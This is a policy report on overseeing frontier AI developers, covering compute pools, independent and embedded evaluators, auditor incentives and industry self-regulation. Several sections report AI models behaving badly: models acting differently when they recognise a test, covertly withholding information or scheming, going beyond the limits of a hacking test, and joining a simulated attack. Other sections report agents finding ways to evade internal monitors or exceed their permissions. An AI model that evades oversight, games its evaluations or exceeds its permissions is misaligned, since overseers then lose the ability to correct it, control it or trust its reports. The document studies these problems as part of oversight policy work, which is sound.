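Members of a pool would also have to trust it with their data and models. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that, on some graphics chips made by AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read data that another had left in the chip's memory. The researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers. Manufacturers can fix particular flaws, and a pool can wipe chips between users, but each member would depend on others to do these things properly.

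Stolen logins are a simpler danger. In May 2020, supercomputing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland shut down machines after intruders used stolen logins to get in. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so a theft at one can give an attacker access to others. Such an attack may set an astronomer back a few weeks, but a developer who keeps a model's weights on the machine could have them stolen.

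The proposed legal definition of a gigafactory, reproduced by EU Monitor, includes "dedicated secure cloud user access environments". It doesn't settle how strongly the operator must separate competing developers, or who checks that it has done so. The strongest separation would give each member its own chips, storage, network and staff. Members could then share almost no idle computing time, and most of the gain from pooling would disappear.

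The need to wipe and check machines between users limits how often they can change hands. If this takes a day for a section of the cluster, the delay equals about 1% of a three-month training run. A Karma pool that tried to reallocate chips every hour would never finish the checks. Members with valuable secrets might accept credits for whole months of machine time, but they couldn't safely use the rapid exchanges for which Vuppalapati and colleagues designed Karma.

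Even perfect separation wouldn't hide everything, because members have to report their demand before compute can be allocated. Suppose the schedule shows that one member has reserved 50,000 chips for sixty days. If each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the job will use about $10^{26}$ operations, the level at which Belfield would require companies to report a training run. This information would be useful to both inspectors and rivals. The schedule would also reveal others' future demand, which a member needs to know to gain by understating its own under Karma. The pool could show the schedule only to its manager, if every member trusted that manager.

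### Evidence that would favour one rule

Records of AI developers' actual demand would help in choosing between credits and fixed shares. If members need the machines at different times, credits could make the pool much more useful. If they all want the newest chips as soon as they arrive, no member will have machine time to lend, and fixed shares would work almost as well with less trouble. Zahedi and Freeman's simulation can't settle this, because it used fifteen-year-old records of ordinary processors and jobs that the pool could divide. Researchers could repeat it with training runs that need thousands of chips at once.

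Experiments could also test how much relative position matters. Researchers could pay some participants for the work they complete and others for finishing ahead of a partner, then offer both groups the same pool of computing time. If the second group refused equal shares or claimed time only to keep it from their partners, the theorems about honest reporting would be a poor guide for frontier developers. Fixed shares based on contribution would then look better, even though they leave some chips idle.

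Judging peer review as a way to allocate compute requires evidence from pools that already use it. The most useful figures would show whether the same few countries win most of the computing time every year and, if so, whether the others reduce their contributions. If the others keep contributing, they presumably value the shared results or the chance to compete, and a safety research pool could probably rely on peer review too.

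## Whether a central evaluator gets enough access and reports honestly

A compute pool can publish how many chip-hours each member received, and members can compare the figures with their own records. An evaluator's report is harder to check, because outsiders rarely know how much of the developer's work the evaluator saw. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A central evaluator would change that only if developers opened their systems to it and it had no reason to soften its findings. There is now a fair amount of evidence about access, while the best evidence about honesty comes from factories in India.

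### What evaluators need and why developers hold it back

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, which leaves developers a lot of discretion over how much access to give.

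Evaluators need access to the model before its release, and ideally to several versions saved during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs that a model is covertly pursuing its own aims can increase during training and then vanish from its written reasoning, so someone who tests only the finished model may see nothing wrong.

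Evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it can do. If the model refuses every request to break into a computer, evaluators can't tell whether it could succeed, and someone who later got around the refusals would find out before they did.

An evaluator needs internal records and conversations with staff to judge a company's precautions. In March 2026, one researcher from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send questions to the model would probably never have found it.

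Time is often what evaluators lack most. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got four. It reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days.

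Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator who has seen one company's training methods will still know them when evaluating a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest barring evaluators from joining competitors for a period, much as the US makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before working for banks they supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator might even pose less risk than an employee, who can often move straight to a competitor.

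Written findings can also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. While evaluation remains voluntary, only developers that invite evaluators in take on this risk. Compulsory evaluation would remove that disadvantage, which is perhaps the best argument for it.

Testing unprotected models is also dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported models going beyond the intended boundaries of a hacking test. A central evaluator that held unprotected versions of every frontier model would need excellent containment.

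The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement a company's own work. This leaves the company to decide when to bring in an outsider.

### What the British and American institutes have obtained

Since CAISI no longer publishes its research, the companies it tests are now a main source of information about its access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, used it to learn how the system's parts fit together, and then attacked the released version. CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It needed further analysis to find a way around those protections. A team with four business days might well have concluded that the flaws were harmless.

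UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same period. OpenAI gave it versions of models that don't refuse requests and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and switched off some protections when the institute asked. This access was deep, but it concerned products and their safeguards. It would have revealed little about how OpenAI contained its own agents during internal tests, where the July attack on Hugging Face began.

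The British AI Security Institute's main problem is that Anthropic and the American government have both been able to keep models from it. Staffing is less of a problem, and the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described its team as one of the largest of its kind in the world.

METR has no legal powers, but four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each supplied their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They included the models' unedited reasoning and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. In return, METR let each company decide which of its non-public facts could be disclosed. METR didn't need approval for its conclusions, but Charnock and colleagues note that the report doesn't mark every place where supporting context is missing. The companies might have shared much less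 if METR had insisted on publishing everything. A central evaluator without legal powers would probably have to accept similar limits on disclosure in exchange for access.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with desks in its offices, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. This kind of arrangement is called embedded evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions about it that a company and its evaluators would have to settle.

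| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; alignment (whether models behave as intended) | All of these, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Computer systems, staff, documents | All of these, with access equal to that of internal staff doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or permanently | Permanently |
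| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
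| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board |

Permanent access makes sense because a company may change its models, monitoring and agents' permissions many times between annual visits. But evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years tend to become friends with them. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. Rotation would be difficult at present because few people are qualified, and each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

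Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether a deletion affected the conclusions. For now, complaints would go no further than the company's board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious cases to reach a government eventually, but expect this to be hard to arrange while companies can decline to take part.

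The precedents for embedded AI evaluators rest on legal duties. The US keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and a meat company can't slaughter animals for sale unless a federal inspector is present. These inspectors work for the government and the company can't send them home, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is there only with the company's permission.

More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists five conditions:

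1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make a payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and they may disagree in public.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator's funding continues regardless.
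5. Evaluators get the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' and other outsiders' data need protection.

The letter is stricter than the GovAI paper about funding and about having several evaluators. It doesn't identify who would keep funding an evaluator after an unfavorable report, but a central funding pool is an obvious candidate.

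### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan for a specialist unit of the consulting firm Accenture to test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But NPR reported that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which looks very much like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out.

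Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It was also talking to METR about taking part at METR's own expense. The Accenture deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

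METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

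OpenAI had already let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, test its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two researchers saw internal code and documents, met some technical staff, and found ways for agents to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had made redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

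The same two organisations separately investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. They couldn't question the model involved, and had to review about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

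OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November. It presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
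| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed; a further assessment of monitoring still awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

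Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit both what it can see and what it can publish. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so only because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. Employees may still hesitate to share awkward information, since OpenAI has to know about the conversation.

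Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, said Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. Korbak may have a grievance over his dismissal, but he also knows what the earlier evaluators could see. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

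The four assessments cover important subjects and could find serious faults. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei had given such checks as a main reason for embedding evaluators. OpenAI also negotiated separate terms with each organisation, so an assessor that held out for more could have lost its place to one that asked for less. A central evaluator, or even a common contract, would strengthen the assessors' position.

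### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit environmental audits by outside firms since the 1990s. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

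The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

1. Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit.
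3. Independent technicians returned to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' measurements. These were the "back-checks".
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit on chimney particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

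Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories' pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varies across factories) relative to the other group. The average drop was modest, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the pool paid them. Incompetence can't explain the difference, because these firms had the same skills and equipment at both kinds of factory. The experiment can't establish which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced the first three together.

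The same four researchers also tested more frequent inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they reported on an experiment that more than doubled the chance of inspection for a randomly chosen group of Gujarat factories. The regulator cited more violations but was no more likely to find the extreme polluters or impose costly penalties, and average pollution didn't fall significantly. Getting more evaluators into AI companies might likewise achieve little if nobody acts on the worst findings.

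### What carries over to AI

Like a Gujarat factory under the old system, an AI company under the White House Accord chooses its own external auditor. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among existing requirements, also requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit. Most of the factories that Gujarat's auditors passed on particulates should have failed, even though those auditors also had professional reputations. The people auditing AI companies may still be entirely honest.

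The experiment supports a central body that oversees evaluators rather than one that replaces them. In Gujarat, many audit firms still did the measurements, while the centre chose them, paid them and checked their work. A central body for AI could similarly send METR to one developer and Apollo to another without running any tests itself, which would preserve some of the variety that advocates of several evaluators want.

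Paying evaluators from a pool would solve less of the problem in AI, because they also depend on companies for access. Even if a pool paid METR generously, METR would still have a reason to go easy on Anthropic if Anthropic could deny it access the next year. Developers would therefore have to agree in advance to admit whichever qualified evaluator the centre sent. Random assignment would also be difficult, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world and many of their staff have worked for a developer or its rival.

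The largest difference is in the back-checks. A second technician can measure a chimney's dust emissions again, and although emissions vary from day to day, repeated measurements give a good estimate of them. Repeating a capability test is less conclusive, because the second evaluator may miss the same ability as the first.

Suppose an evaluator gains $g$ from passing a model falsely, perhaps through continued access. The centre repeats the test with probability $p$, the repeat exposes the false pass with probability $d$, and exposure costs the evaluator $L$. Honesty pays when

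$$p \times d \times L > g$$

If the centre repeats a fifth of tests, $L$ has to be more than 5 times $g$ when repeats expose every false pass, and more than 10 times $g$ when they expose only half.

A heavy penalty would also fall on honest evaluators who missed something. Suppose an honest evaluator misses 20% of dangerous abilities and one that shades its reports misses 50%. If the centre checks three dangerous models and punishes anyone who missed at least two, it catches the dishonest evaluator half the time and wrongly punishes the honest one about 10% of the time. If it checks thirty models and punishes anyone who missed at least eleven, it catches the dishonest evaluator about 95% of the time and wrongly punishes the honest one about 3% of the time. There are only a handful of frontier models a year, so the centre would have far fewer cases to judge evaluators by than Gujarat, which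 had hundreds of factories.

The centre could judge evaluators' conduct more easily than their results. It could check whether they ran the tests they promised, spent the agreed time, kept full records and reported every failure, even when there is no definite answer about the model's ability. An evaluator could follow every step and still miss a danger, but would find it harder to hide one it knew about.

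Gujarat's regulator could also close factories, so their owners had good reason to fear a truthful report. CAISI would have no such power under OpenAI's plan, so honest reports might change behaviour less than they did in Gujarat, unless customers or investors took them seriously.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest evaluator with full access can get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently during a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%, whether a central body or a company ran them.

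This is already a practical problem. Charnock and colleagues cite research which found that, during one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. The model may have recognised evaluations more often than that, since models don't necessarily write down everything that affects their behaviour.

Improvements are also hard to judge when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut o3's "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in tests. OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. In another case, Anthropic's automated tests missed severe misalignment in a version of a model that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated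 attack on Hugging Face.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic about what tests can establish. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat on a task aren't doing so for some very long-term goal beyond the task. But he also thinks it is very difficult to know how far results apply outside the settings tested. Both can be true because a test can rule out one explanation for bad behaviour without predicting how often the behaviour will occur.

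Apollo Research (2026) gives models' awareness of tests as a reason for deeper access. An embedded evaluator can read records of ordinary work, in which a model has less reason to suspect a test, and examine versions from earlier in training. This is an advantage over testing from outside. But the records are enormous, and the Hugging Face investigation showed the problems that arise when a small team has to rely on AI agents to read them. A central evaluator could afford a larger team, though it would have to recruit from the same few dozen organisations.

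### Evidence for and against a central evaluator

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI models if they knew the right answers beforehand. They could train some models to hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, then give evaluators a mix of these and ordinary models. The developer would choose and pay half of the evaluators, while a central pool would assign and pay the other half. If both groups had the same access and time, any difference in false passes would come from how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

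Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If evaluators hired by developers falsely passed 40% of the altered models and those from the pool passed 20%, researchers would need about eighty assessments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A few dozen organisations could do several assessments each, but results from the same organisation would tend to be similar, so the trial would need more assessments in total. A planted ability might also be easier or harder to find than one that arose in normal training.

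A cheaper comparison would have two evaluators examine the same company at the same time. If Anthropic and METR reach an agreement, Accenture and METR could study the same monitoring system without seeing each other's drafts. A harsher report from METR wouldn't prove that Accenture had been too lenient, since METR might just have better researchers or less tolerance for risk. Stronger evidence would be serious problems that appear in Accenture's private notes but not in its public report. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's released models in 2025, which OpenAI published, can't serve as this comparison because the evaluators were competitors.

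Published scores could reveal the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors, a cluster of results just under the limit. If a common standard limited models to succeeding in 5% of attempts at some dangerous task, and evaluators hired by developers kept reporting 4.8% or 4.9%, somebody should repeat those tests. Detecting a cluster would require many scores and a shared limit. Developers who worked honestly to get just under the limit would produce a similar cluster, but repeating the tests would distinguish their results from false reports.

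Investigators could also check, after each serious incident, whether evaluators had examined the system before it failed, what they had reported, and whether the company had refused them anything they needed. If evaluators from a central pool had repeatedly warned of such failures and those hired by developers hadn't, the case for the centre would be strong. If both had missed the failures because they lacked access, changing who paid them would do little good, and a legal right to enter would matter more. If evaluators hired by developers under the Forum's conditions gave as many accurate warnings as those from the pool, a common contract might be enough.

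## Whether rival companies can police each other

A rival developer has reason to look for faults in a competitor's model without being paid, and it has the staff and computers to find them. Supporters of a common body hope to use rivals' expertise to stop members from cutting corners. Critics expect the members to write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and to seek permission for agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid. Both have happened in older industries, sometimes within the same organisation.

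### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches the operators at work, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings aren't public, but the heads of the other utilities hear them at a private annual meeting.

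The utilities had a strong reason to take this seriously, because another meltdown anywhere could have led the government to close everyone's plants. That is why Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. If pressure from INPO and the insurer fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can shut a plant down.

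The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the NRC mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Criticism from peers had much more influence once the plant was earning nothing. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's leaders, and the company's two top executives soon left.

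American plants did become more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. INPO probably helped, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and every plant belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors noticed that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found the damage in 2002, when the acid was almost all the way through.

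### Brokers under a federal regulator

FINRA, Hassabis's model for an AI body, has powers that INPO lacks. Nearly every American brokerage firm that deals with the public must join. FINRA examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. FINRA can also bar individual brokers from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

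In a typical year FINRA collects tens of millions of dollars in fines, expels a few firms and bars a couple of hundred people. These figures show that it uses its powers, but not whether it targets the right firms. A committee of its board reported in 2009 that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite several warnings.

The worst episode involved FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which supervised the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. On 1,000 shares, a quarter-dollar gap was worth $250 to the dealers, compared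 with $125 for a gap of an eighth.

The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD had also been tougher on a group of newer firms whose fast trading cost the dealers money. It agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. The problem was exposed only when two outsiders used public price data, even though the NASD had always had the power to punish its members and had a federal supervisor.

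In 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't wield that much government power unsupervised. An industry body would probably face the same objection if Congress gave it the power to keep AI models off the market.

### Responsible Care

A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later, the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents, but they assessed their own progress. During the 1990s the association didn't require outside checks of these assessments or expel anyone for breaking the codes.

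Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical facilities, owned by some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government, weighting each chemical by how harmful it was. They compared each facility's emissions with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business, then compared members of the programme with other companies.

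Members were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with. After the programme started, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. A company could apparently use the programme's reputation without doing much of the work.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four industry programmes and found that dirtier companies also tended to join other programmes that lacked serious penalties. The exception was a forestry programme, which expelled members for breaking its rules and attracted relatively clean companies. The threat of expulsion may therefore improve a programme partly by discouraging the worst companies from joining. That would make membership a more reliable sign of good conduct, but in AI it could keep out the most careless developer, which is the one others most want to restrain.

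Responsible Care may have done better on accidents than on pollution, which is what King and Lenox measured. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly 70%, although their separate study of pollution found that members did worse than comparable companies. An explosion harms a company's own equipment and staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If the same is true of AI, developers might police the theft of their models fairly well without penalties, but do worse on dangers to outsiders.

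| | INPO | FINRA | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes, but it would lose its main insurance | Almost never, if it deals with the public | Yes |
| Who checks its conduct? | INPO staff and visitors from other companies | FINRA's examiners | The company itself |
| What happens if it does badly? | Pressure from peers, higher premiums | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Very little |
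| Who stands behind the body? | The NRC | The SEC | No dedicated regulator |

Fines don't seem essential, since INPO managed without them. But a company that ignored INPO faced expensive consequences from an insurer and a regulator that didn't depend on its goodwill. INPO also sent people to see for themselves how a plant was run. Responsible Care had neither such consequences nor such inspections during the period King and Lenox studied. SAFA, which is planned without government oversight, would have outside testers, but companies that ignored it might not face expensive consequences.

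INPO also worked under easier conditions than a similar body for AI would. Most American utilities were regional monopolies when they founded it, so they lost no customers by teaching another plant to run safely. AI developers compete for the same customers. An accident at one developer might bring stricter rules for all of them, as one at a nuclear plant might, or it might send that developer's customers to its rivals.

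### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried peer inspection on a small scale. They tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each company gave the other access through its API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model, and relaxed some of its models' safeguards for the tests.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
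|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Flattery of users, help with misuse, self-preservation, whistleblowing, undermining oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| Good results | o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on most tests | The Claude models were good at keeping to the developer's instructions |
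| Bad results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with dangerous requests | The Claude models resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

These results are partly encouraging, because each company published unflattering findings about the other and praised the other's models where they did better than its own. But neither company shared its models' weights or any unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 shortly before publication, so Anthropic didn't test OpenAI's newest model. Customers already had the models that were tested, so the findings could improve later versions but couldn't delay a release.

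The tests also showed that a model's ranking can depend on who chooses the scoring rule. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Suppose one model gets 20 answers right and 10 wrong and refuses 70, while another gets 50 right and 40 wrong and refuses 10. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for mistakes, the second model wins by 50 to 20. With a one-point penalty for each mistake, they tie on 10, and with a two-point penalty, the first wins by 0 to −30. A company could therefore choose the rule that favoured its own product without falsifying any results.

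A company can also easily cut off a rival's access to its models. Anthropic ended OpenAI's general API access that same August, after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude's coding tools in breach of its terms, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* reports. Anthropic said it would keep some access open for safety evaluation. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and said that comparing models was standard industry practice.

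The two companies later discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other again. They and their lawyers worked on it earlier in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. Some outlets described the talks in September as continuing, but The Information's original headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests the companies had come close to a deal at some earlier point. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented it as a completed agreement.

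Elon Musk proposed in September that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, Fladgate reports. This would solve the timing problem, and a competitor might try harder to find faults than an auditor who hopes to be hired again. But the tester would learn what its rival was about to sell, and could copy the idea or launch its own product sooner. It might also exaggerate a fault to delay the rival.

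Regular testing could instead make companies too lenient with each other. Suppose a harsh report costs its target 10 in lost sales, of which the tester wins 4. If both companies write harsh reports, each loses a net 6, while if both go easy, neither loses anything. In a single exchange, each would do better by being harsh, whatever the other did. But companies that test each other every few months might learn to go easy, because a company that writes a harsh report can expect one in return. A central body could make this harder by assigning testers at random and giving an independent evaluator the full records.

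### What competition law allows

Safety cooperation between rival companies may be restricted by section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as automatically illegal ("per se" violations). They judge most others under a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

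Sharing technical safety information is usually lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing information such as discrete threat indicators, model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques to sharing cybersecurity information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that they did not regard competition law as an obstacle to sharing cybersecurity information. Discussions of release dates, training spending and the pace of development are riskier because they concern what each company will sell and when. Any company can slow down on its own, but a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to limit output.

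A good motive isn't a reliable defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended as protection against cheap and dangerous buildings. The Justice Department had earlier accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to agree that none of them would fit new equipment before the others. The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. Their case is an awkward precedent for AI companies because the carmakers had also presented their cooperation as a public service.

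Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. However, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

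### The Banks-Schiff bill

On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with one sponsor from each party in the House (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Under the bill, competition law would not bar companies from exchanging information and assistance about listed AI security risks, or from agreeing to delay or limit a model's development or release because of those risks.

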